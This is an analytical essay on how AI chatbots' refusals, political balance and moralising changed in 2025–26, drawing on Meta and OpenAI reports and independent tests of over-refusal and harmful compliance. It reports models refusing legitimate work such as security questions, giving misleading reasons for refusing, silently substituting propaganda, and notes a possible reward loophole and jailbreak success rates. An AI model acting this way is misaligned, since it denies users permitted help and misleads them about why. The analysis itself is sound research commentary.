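Meta published a before-and-after figure for refusals of political questions but not for refusals of harmful requests. Companies leave out results for many reasons, so the omission isn't evidence of a bad result. But Meta was well placed to measure whether harmful compliance rose, and the public has had to rely on outside researchers' evaluations instead.

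### The argument over "both sides"

Meta based its case for the change on the claim that leading models "historically have leaned left". Brookings accepts that chatbots have skewed liberal and says this was sometimes deliberate. It warns that political pressure to make chatbots more conservative to please the administration would fundamentally undermine trust in them.

A left-right scale may also be too simple. Axios points out that much of the training data is in American English, which biases models towards the perspectives common in that language. Llama 4 officially supports twelve languages, including Hindi, Thai and Italian, and both sides of an American debate about guns or healthcare may seem odd to someone in Italy.

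Even if models did lean left, presenting both sides is the right fix only for some questions, such as the minimum wage, where people disagree about values as well as facts. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* objects that optimising for balance can create a false equivalence when one side argues from data and the other from conspiracy theories. Its example is QAnon, a fringe movement that perhaps got more airtime than it deserved. GLAAD's complaint about conversion therapy is similar.

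Meta's stated aim of responding to different viewpoints "without passing judgment" is open to this objection because its announcement, unlike OpenAI's rules, doesn't include an instruction to consider how well the evidence supports each view. Meta may still have applied such a test in practice.

The missing test prompts would help settle this. If Meta's contentious topics were all like the death penalty, then halving the rate of strong lean was the right change for a neutral assistant. If they included whether vaccines cause autism, a flat, correct "no" might have counted as a strong lean, and the model could have improved its score by becoming vaguer.

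The suggested system prompt tells the model that it can write from a particular perspective and doesn't ask for balance, so a user who wants a one-sided essay should get one. The false-equivalence objection is stronger when someone asks a factual question and the model presents a fringe claim as one of two respectable answers, since someone who asks for a one-sided essay knows what they are getting.

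Jesse Dodge's defence of refusals in Axios would apply even if Llama 4 handled every dispute fairly. A model that serves schools, banks and teenagers may have to decline some requests that one of those groups would find acceptable. Meta could reply that developers can add restrictions themselves, but that does little for people who use the model without them. Still, Dodge's argument is more convincing for dangerous requests than for the political questions Meta counted, where it is harder to see whom a refusal protects.

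### What Meta reported for Muse Spark

In April 2025 Meta promised to keep reducing the rate of strong political lean in its models' answers. A year later it released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) says the company's evaluations showed Muse Spark to be "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias", but gives no figure.

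Meta says it taught earlier models to handle specific scenarios one at a time, for example by refusing or by pointing the user to a trusted source. For Muse Spark, it turned its guidelines, including those on handling different viewpoints, into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them.

Meta said its full safety report would contain all the evaluation results. The report's table of contents has no heading for political lean or political refusals, and on content safety Meta says that Meta AI met its internal standards but withholds the numbers. In one test related to differences in outlook, the model had to predict which reply a particular person in one of five countries would prefer. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weak evidence about political bias, so readers can't tell from these results whether Meta kept its promise.

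Meta did publish refusal rates for harmless prompts in general. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model explicitly declined, even if it then offered an alternative. On 1,263 prompts from *OR-Bench*, Muse Spark refused 8.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused about 2%. Meta AI, which adds further safeguards to Muse Spark, refused 11.2% in its default mode and 5.1% in its slower "Thinking" mode. The safeguards had a larger effect on legitimate cybersecurity questions asked in chat, of which Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% and Meta AI's default mode refused 30.3%. Meta conceded that the product's defences may be "overly aggressive".

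These rates aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, because the prompts are different and most aren't about politics. But a year after Meta advertised fewer refusals, its assistant refused almost a third of legitimate security questions in the default mode. Muse Spark was also harder for outsiders to check than Llama 4, because Meta launched it only inside its own products, without downloadable weights or an interface for researchers to send test prompts in bulk.

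## Independent tests of whether models refuse and lecture less

The best test of the companies' announcements would be to give the same prompts to models released before and after early 2025 and grade all the answers the same way. Few outsiders have come close. SpeechMap, a volunteer project, has run its prompts on more than 250 models of different ages. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has assessed the main chatbots three times since February 2024. Most other researchers tested only models that were current in 2025 or 2026, so their results show how those models behave but not whether the new rules changed that behavior.

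### Writing one side of an argument

SpeechMap's volunteers ask models to write contentious material on subjects such as politics, protest and national symbols. A judge model marks each reply as complete, evasive or a denial. The main score is the share of complete replies, so replacing refusals with polite evasions doesn't improve it, as it might have in the test behind Meta's drop in refusals from 7% to below 2%.

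In April 2025, dev.ua relayed a TechCrunch report on the project's early findings. OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer political prompts over time. GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest model family, was somewhat more willing to answer, but less so than one of the company's 2024 models. Grok 3 was the most permissive, answering 96.2% of the prompts.

GPT-4.1 thus moved in the direction OpenAI had announced two months earlier. But OpenAI had already instructed its models in the 2024 Model Spec to argue any side of a debate, and they had grown more reluctant anyway. The February revision may have helped reverse this unannounced drift, though the reversal was still incomplete in April.

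The Future of Free Speech found a clearer change. In its February 2024 assessment of six systems, it concluded that broad and vague rules often unduly restricted speech. By 1 April 2025 it saw signs that some models were becoming less restrictive. Llama 4 can't have contributed to this, because Meta released it four days later.

For its October 2025 report *That Violates My Policies*, the think tank The Future of Free Speech sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 and Grok 4. The prompts asked for arguments or social media posts from a particular viewpoint on subjects such as human rights, misinformation and elections. The report says that outright refusals have declined and become rare, and that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have improved notably. Grok 4 got a perfect score, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically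 refused the prompts.

This is the best independent evidence that refusals on contested topics fell, though it is coarse. With 64 prompts, a single reply changes a model's rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and the researchers describe their 2024 exercise as similar to the later one, not identical. The result also makes OpenAI's revision a less convincing explanation for the change in its own models, because if Anthropic's and Google's models became more open too, industry-wide factors such as better training or similar user complaints could explain much of that change.

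The two projects use different criteria to rank openness, and their results differ. In a later update, SpeechMap placed OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 developers, using an average weighted towards each developer's most recent releases. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) ranks GPT-5 second and Claude Sonnet 4 third out of eight models. The think tank's ranking is a poor guide to how often a model refuses, because it also gives credit for published policies, transparency and support for media literacy. On the prompts alone, the think tank found the models from xAI, Meta and Mistral most open, but Meta and Mistral came fifth and sixth overall.

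SpeechMap's ranking has a different weakness for this purpose, because a developer can fall down the list while its own models become more open if its competitors' models open up faster. OpenAI's 16th place shows that its models were restrictive compared with late entrants such as Mistral's, but not that they had become more restrictive since February 2025.

### How settings and judges change the score

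The scores of the most permissive models show how much can change without a new policy on contested topics.

| Model and setting | Share of prompts answered in full |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 98% |
| Mistral 3 Large | 98.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, original system prompt | 77.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, revised system prompt | 94.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, original system prompt | 77.9% |
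| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, revised system prompt | 97.9% |
| Grok 4.20 with reasoning | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning | 62.6% |

After SpeechMap published its first scores for Grok 4 Fast, someone at xAI asked the project to test the model again. The company had changed the system prompt, and this alone raised the scores by 17 and 20 points. The higher scores reflect well on xAI, but they also show that a developer can respond to a public test by adjusting the behaviour it measures.

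xAI is known for having few restrictions, but Grok 4.20 failed to answer more than a third of the prompts in one of its modes. This result is harder to explain as a choice. xAI offers the model with and without "reasoning", in which it works through a problem at length before answering. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode, or that training for reasoning changed its behaviour in other ways as a side effect.

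The choice of judge also affects the results. Because of rising costs, SpeechMap switched its judge from OpenAI's GPT-4o to xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, which cut the average cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. Having a Grok model grade other Grok models is awkward, but no Grok model was among the ten whose scores rose most.

The project re-graded all 569,000 responses from 269 models. About 31,000 labels (5%) changed, and the overall share of complete replies went from 63.8% to 63.6%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of the evasive category, which falls between complete and denial and includes some replies where a model refuses and then supplies exactly what the user wanted. Only 849 replies switched between complete and denial, so the two judges almost always agreed on what was a full answer and what was a refusal.

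Individual models' scores moved further than the average, even though their replies had not changed. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.5% to 74.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%. A gap of a few points between two models that tend to evade therefore means little, and Meta's improvement of about five points is no larger than some of these shifts. But a change of judge is very unlikely to explain the 36-point gap between Grok 4.20's two modes.

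### Why the tests disagree

A model can refuse most of SpeechMap's prompts and still look very open in a test with an easier task. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* introduces AI Watchman, a system that every two weeks sends a model the words "repeat after me" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page. The researchers used 3,121 pages on 421 social issues. They took most of the issues from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet.

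Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to copy 3.9% of the Wikipedia pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. These rates are low because Wikipedia's text is neutral and the model only has to copy it. A model has more reason to decline a request for a speech defending an unpopular cause, because it has to compose the argument itself.

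The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which the researchers treat as confirmation that OpenAI's newer model refuses less, comes almost entirely from refusals that cited the length of the text. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to be practical, yet by early September it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. The true difference in willingness to discuss social issues probably lies between the gaps with and without length-based refusals. OpenAI released both models after its February 2025 revision, so neither can serve as a baseline for testing the new rules.

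AI Watchman's refusal rates also don't count replies in which a model avoids the task without saying so. DeepSeek responded to a page about Taiwan with a different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or left out passages, which is the kind of partial answer OpenAI encourages under safe completion. A shift from refusals to partial answers would lower the refusal rate in this test even if users got no more of the text they asked for.

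The Oversight Board's study shows the effect of the task more directly, because the researchers gave the same ten models three kinds of request in March 2026. They asked for critical protest flyers and satirical limericks, for yes-or-no opinions, and for texts that justified violence or joked about it. The targets were leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, including China and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Chile and the United Kingdom, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. Their refusal classifiers matched human reviewers 97% of the time.

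| Request | Refused, places with permissive laws | Refused, places with restrictive laws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification of violence or violent satire | 94% | 92% |

The same models look fairly open in some rows and very restrictive in others. The 41% is partly a result of how the Board defined refusal, which included replies that gave both sides roughly equal space and reached no verdict. OpenAI's Model Spec treats that kind of reply as the right default on moral questions, so a model could follow OpenAI's rules closely and still do badly on the Board's opinion questions.

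Llama 4 almost never declined to give an opinion, and it wrote every critical flyer and limerick about the authorities in the permissive places. It refused 30% of these writing requests for the restrictive places. It rejected all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and did the same for the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but made every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles. Meta's claimed refusal rate of under 2% could still be true if its prompts mainly concerned US debates. The Board also used its own short system prompt instead of Meta's template, which bans refusing political prompts. The Board's prompt told models to follow the user's instructions exactly. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust but had no role in the study.

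The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make some flyers, claiming that it didn't make such material about any political leader, then made all five that the researchers requested about Trump. The Board could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response when the study came out and received no immediate reply.

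Tang describes the systems as chatbots, but the Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so the products people use may refuse more. The Board also asked everything in English. Tang cites a separate study in which ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

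The Future of Free Speech found that every model except DeepSeek's was more likely to write an abstract argument than a social media post for the same view. The think tank suggests that models may be more cautious about text that a user could publish immediately. Some models also reversed the user's position. When Princeton University researchers who contributed to the October 2025 report asked for posts opposing a particular view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, which a simple count of refusals would record as answers.

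Models that were permissive in one area were not always permissive in others. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks containing political criticism, and they had the lowest refusal rates for requests involving violence, at 73% and 72%. But Gemini 3 Flash was among the models most reluctant to give a political opinion, and Llama 4, which gave opinions freely, refused 91% of the violent requests. Those requests were for arguments and satire, not practical help with an attack, so they are weak evidence about more dangerous kinds of compliance.

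### Changes without an announcement

A model's behaviour on a contested topic can also change between rounds of testing. AI Watchman found that GPT-4.1 refused 20% of pages about Israel's global image on 18 August 2025 and 60% on 1 September. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards.

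OpenAI had announced nothing that would explain either change. The researchers note that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week and the war in Gaza was in the news, but they treat any connection as speculation. The samples were also small, with at most ten pages per topic, so the increase for Israel involved about four pages and GPT-5's spike on abortion involved two. GPT-5 declined to repeat those two pages because of medical or procedural detail, which looks more like caution about dangerous information than avoidance of a political subject.

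The researchers reran some of the prompts 100 times each to check whether the abortion result was due to chance. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it in less obvious ways the other 12 times. A control page on skilled workers drew no explicit refusals. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. The reruns support the researchers' view that refusals on abortion increased. They also show that a single attempt at a borderline prompt can be misleading.

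If GPT-4.1 can become stricter about one subject within two weeks, any comparison of models before and after February 2025 depends partly on when the tests took place. Repeating tests often enough to allow for this is expensive. One round of AI Watchman on GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210, and the researchers estimate that repeated runs to measure random variation could raise their costs a hundredfold.

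### Whether refusals became less preachy

None of these tests measures the lectures that users complained about most, such as moral comments attached to an answer about politics. The closest evidence concerns the tone of refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They took 132 of the prompts from an existing safety test and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-5.5 to classify all 3,200 replies, after checking its labels against their own on 100 replies.

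For each reply, they recorded whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all and, if it did not comply, what reason it gave.

| Reason for refusing | What the model does | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Declines without explanation | 23% |
| Ability | Claims that it lacks the tools, knowledge or human qualities needed | 1% |
| Policy | Cites its guidelines or its developer's rules | 6% |
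| Ethics | Describes the request as harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |

Finally, they noted whether the model refused explicitly, as in "I can't write that", or left the user to infer the refusal. They also looked for eleven features that might accompany a refusal. Some soften it, such as an apology or an expression of concern, while others express disapproval, such as condemning the request or recommending a morally better course of action. Models also offered to help with something safer in 55% of refusals and provided a safer alternative in 39%.

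The older models apologised more and explained less when they refused. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and Meta's two Llama 3.1 models usually gave none either. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, OpenAI's models became more likely to pass judgment on the request and to redirect the user. Anthropic's models changed less in this respect, since Claude 3 Opus already passed judgment on requests in 2024.

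A change in OpenAI's rules may help explain this result, which at first seems the opposite of what the company promised. Until September 2025, OpenAI preferred one-sentence refusals, which left the model no room to moralise after apologising and declining. Safe completions are usually longer and often explain what is wrong with the original request.

Li and colleagues' categories also make the models sound preachier than users might find them. A refusal that says a plan could injure someone is classed under ethics, even if its tone is mild. Every prompt was harmful, so some disapproval may have been reasonable. The judge identified apologies reliably, but it agreed only moderately with the human labels on whether a response recommended a morally better course. The fall in apologies is therefore better established than the rise in moralising, and neither result shows how the same models respond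 to a harmless question about abortion or gun control.

Responses also varied by type of harm. Models refused 95% of requests about violent crime and 92% of those about sex-related crime, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Refusals did not always show compassion where a user might need it. Li and colleagues found sympathy or concern in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate. Some of these expressions of concern were themselves insulting. For example, when a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others.

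Models expressed the most sympathy, and condemned the request least often, when they refused requests about suicide and self-harm. Even so, about 40% of these refusals presented what the user wanted to do as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who harm themselves, and the researchers worry that moral criticism could add to the shame these users already feel.

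## Does refusing less have to mean helping with more harm?

Independent tests suggest that several leading models refused fewer contested requests in 2025 than a year earlier. Whether such a drop increases harmful compliance depends on how the developer achieves it. If the developer makes the model answer doubtful requests it used to decline, harmful compliance rises because some of those requests are harmful. The developer can instead make the model better at recognising harmful requests. The model then stops refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program, but still refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour.

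### A worked example

Suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Three invented models handle them as follows.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Total refusals | Harmful requests helped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 495 (5%) | 96 | 591 | 4 (4%) |
| B | 99 (1%) | 90 | 189 | 10 (10%) |
| C | 99 (1%) | 96 | 195 | 4 (4%) |

A is a cautious older model, and B and C are two possible replacements. Both replacements cut refusals by about two thirds, so their refusal totals are nearly the same, but B gives harmful help 2.5 times as often as C. The totals don't show this difference because most of A's refusals are mistakes, so almost any large change in the total has to come from harmless requests. The total is even less informative about harmful requests when they are rarer.

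*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates the two effects with signal detection theory, a statistical method for describing how well a detector tells signals from noise. Here an unsafe request is the signal and a refusal is the alarm. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

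d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a higher c means it tends to refuse less overall.

By these formulas, A has a d′ of 3.4, B 3.6 and C 4.1. If A kept the same d′ but answered more requests, until it refused only 1% of harmless ones, it would help with about 14% of harmful ones. B does a little better than that, but most of its drop in refusals comes from a lower threshold for answering. C matches A's record on harmful requests only because it is much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

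The paper found that system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from safe ones. Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4 includes an instruction not to refuse political prompts, and it probably works the same way. But a prompt can also help a model tell harmful requests from safe ones. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), researchers told a small version of Llama 2 to reason about each request before answering. It then answered 94% of the safe questions in *XSTest*, up from 86%, and the researchers report that it was no less safe. Telling a model to think about a request may therefore have a different effect from telling it to be less strict.

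Mistakes are most common among requests that are hard to classify. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a method for finding harmless prompts close to the line between what a model answers and what it refuses. Models refused these far more often than the ordinary *OR-Bench* prompts. To reduce mistaken refusals, a developer has to change the model's behaviour near that line, which is presumably also where refusing less allows the most harm.

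### What comparisons between models show

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models with downloadable weights. The prompts came from *XSTest*, *OR-Bench*, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about social groups) and BOLD (harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). Two judge models sorted more than 7.1 million replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Each model's harmful compliance rate was the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

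Across the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). If models had to refuse more harmless requests in order to help with fewer harmful ones, r would be clearly negative. Four models show how widely the combinations of the two rates varied on *OR-Bench*. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
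|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

On these prompts, Qwen answers nearly all harmless requests without helping with many harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, often refuses harmless requests but still helps with many harmful ones, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 do look like opposite ends of a trade-off between the two measures.

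The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as any other. Al Hasan and Biswas's full table lists 22 models, and without Airavata the correlation on *OR-Bench* is about −0.38. That would be a moderate trade-off, although with so few models it could be due to chance.

The harm measurements are also weak. *OR-Bench* supplied only 655 harmful prompts, so Llama 3's harmful compliance rate of 0.30% represents two replies. Scores from the two judge models, Llama and Qwen, correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 1.12% with the Qwen judge but 0.11% with the Llama judge, which the main results rely on.

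However, an earlier comparison of 32 models in *OR-Bench* found that those rejecting more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models rejected the most of both, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of either kind.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The *OR-Bench* comparison included leading closed models, which Al Hasan and Biswas left out, and used about 1,000 harmless prompts that several large models had refused. It also counted how often models rejected harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. If a model responds to a hateful prompt by correcting its premise, *OR-Bench* counts that as a failure to reject the prompt, but Al Hasan and Biswas don't count it as unsafe.

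Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer loosens a model it already has. Skilled drivers may drive faster than nervous ones without crashing more often, even though every driver would be safer going slower. Similarly, each model in the audit could become more harmful if its developer made it refuse less, even if the correlation across models were zero. Qwen's low error rates reflect everything its developer did in training, so the audit doesn't show how Qwen would behave if its developer changed only how often it refuses.

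Comparing successive versions from one developer addresses the question more directly, and these comparisons show both patterns. In *OR-Bench*, OpenAI's later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts but were also less safe, as expected from a lower bar for answering. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, Qwen's 7B model refused 0.85% of harmless prompts in version 1.5, 2.91% in version 2 and 0.80% in version 2.5, while harmful compliance fell from 4.30% to 0.33% and then to 0.16%. Some of version 2's safety came from extra refusals, but version 2.5 dropped those refusals without becoming more harmful, which looks like better recognition of which prompts are harmful.

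Meta's results are harder to interpret. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal fell from 11.12% to 3.67%, and harmful compliance rose by only one reply in 655. Llama 3.3 70B, from the generation Meta later used as its baseline for Llama 4, refused just 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 4.36% of harmful ones. Its greater willingness to answer may explain those unsafe answers, but Llama 3.3 is also almost nine times as large as the other two models, and the audit did not cover Llama 4.

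### Training a model to avoid both errors

Developers change many things between versions, so a cleaner test would change only part of the training. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test for *FalseReject*. Besides test prompts, they produced about 15,000 training examples, each pairing an alarming but harmless prompt with a model answer. The answer distinguishes the prompt's safe and unsafe readings, responds fully to the safe one and urges caution about the other.

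Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of each base model, which had gone through no safety training, on about 12,000 general examples. They trained another copy on a similar set plus 1,300 of the *FalseReject* examples. The general examples came from either Tulu-3, which contains ordinary instructions and answers, or OpenThoughts, which contains long worked reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on harmless prompts and on sets of harmful ones, including StrongREJECT and Sorry-Bench. The results for Llama 3 8B were typical.

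| Training examples | Harmless *OR-Bench* prompts answered at least in part | StrongREJECT prompts handled safely | Sorry-Bench prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 | 44.58% | 99.36% | 94.67% |
| Tulu-3 and *FalseReject* | 64.67% | 99.68% | 95.56% |
| OpenThoughts | 98.33% | 38.34% | 32.89% |
| OpenThoughts and *FalseReject* | 100% | 100% | 97.78% |

With the added examples, Tulu-3 answered 20 percentage points more of the harmless prompts without handling harmful ones any worse. Qwen 2.5 7B improved in the same way, from 53.30% to 77.48% on *OR-Bench* and from 91.78% to 94.67% on Sorry-Bench. The OpenThoughts model had the opposite problem, refusing very few prompts of any kind, and the added examples made it far safer without making it over-refuse.

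Zhang and colleagues also tried several jailbreaks, which rework a prompt to get past a model's safety training. Training on the *FalseReject* examples lowered the attack success rate slightly in every reported test. Against the strongest attack on Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 87.0% to 84.5%, so the model was still very easy to trick.

The scoring favours this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues counted a safe partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model could score 100% on both by always giving a careful partial answer, without learning to tell the prompts apart. Human annotators agreed with the judge model's labels 92.5% of the time, which suggests that the labels were sound but does not address this problem. The training prompts also drew on material from *OR-Bench* and Sorry-Bench, so the models may have had some advantage on those tests. Safety also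 held on StrongREJECT, which was not a listed source.

The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance if it also teaches caution. It is weaker evidence about what companies did in 2025, because they were adjusting models that already had safety training. A developer who only adds examples of compliance, or removes examples of refusal, might get a different result.

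### How safe completion works

OpenAI adopted a training method called safe completion, which teaches its models to give careful partial answers. It introduced the method with GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after the revised Model Spec. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the method and the problem it was meant to solve.

OpenAI researchers asked o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, for the electrical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly. The February Model Spec had accepted a similar weakness, since users with bad intentions could get more help by not revealing their purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, points out that the person asking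 could be preparing for a Fourth of July display or building explosives. GPT-5 declined to supply the figures when given the engineering version, but referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

Training begins with examples. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the written policy for that kind of content and tells it to choose one of three responses:

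- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a general answer without working detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it;
- a refusal with a brief reason and a safer alternative, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer but leaves out the policy text, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

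Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores each answer for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. If a user asks a question whose answer could be used to cause harm, full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Because that reward is the highest of the three, training makes the model more likely to answer that way.

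Multiplying the scores may leave a loophole, because OpenAI gives borderline, low-severity violations an intermediate safety score instead of zero. A fully helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy, with a safety score of 0.8, would earn 0.8 overall and beat the fully safe explanation. How often this happens depends on the scores the reward models give in practice, which Yuan and colleagues do not report.

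OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. It had told models to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, models should refuse if the answer would make harm materially easier, so they may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. Safe completion thus lets models give more general information while still withholding practical detail, but a simple count of refusals would reflect only the looser rule on general information.

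### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion, and kept the rest of the training the same. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, sampled four answers to each prompt and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained version on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on prompts that were plainly benign or malicious.

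Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. A model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, because a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found many such alternatives, offered as safer help, in later models' refusals.

OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each answer.

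| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental model | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is the best evidence here, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its design, training data and general ability. In that pair, safe completion made answers much more helpful and slightly safer, and reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers. They still judged about one answer in ten unsafe.

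Yuan and colleagues also tested models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless. The experimental safe-completion model was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to one of these prompts, a grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model failed.

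On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the experimental safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues report this in a footnote and argue that the extra failures were probably less severe. But these prompts are the clearest test of harmful compliance in the study, and illicit behaviour accounts for 67% of the prompts. Refusal training may still be a little safer when users openly state bad intentions.

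OpenAI designed the method, chose the prompts, wrote the policy and ran the automatic graders. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether both experimental models were trained on the new policy on illicit behaviour. If one was trained on the old policy but graded against the new one, some of the safety gain could come from the change of standard. The human reviews are more convincing on this point because the reviewers used their own judgment. The study also didn't test whether an attacker could collect partial answers over several turns and piece them together, an obvious way to exploit a model that gives partial help instead of refusing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has since criticised safe completion after testing GPT-5.

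Developers can make refusals more useful without allowing partial answers to restricted requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. OpenAI changed its training method and its policy on illicit behaviour together, so a difference in harmful compliance between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier models could come from either change, from the February Model Spec or from GPT-5's greater ability. Outsiders can't repeat the controlled comparison because OpenAI released neither of the experimental models.

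## What developers' own safety tests showed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compare new models with older ones and publish some of the results in system cards. The two most useful measures are how often a model replies safely to harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Each is hard to interpret without the other, but companies sometimes publish only one.

### OpenAI's first results after its revision

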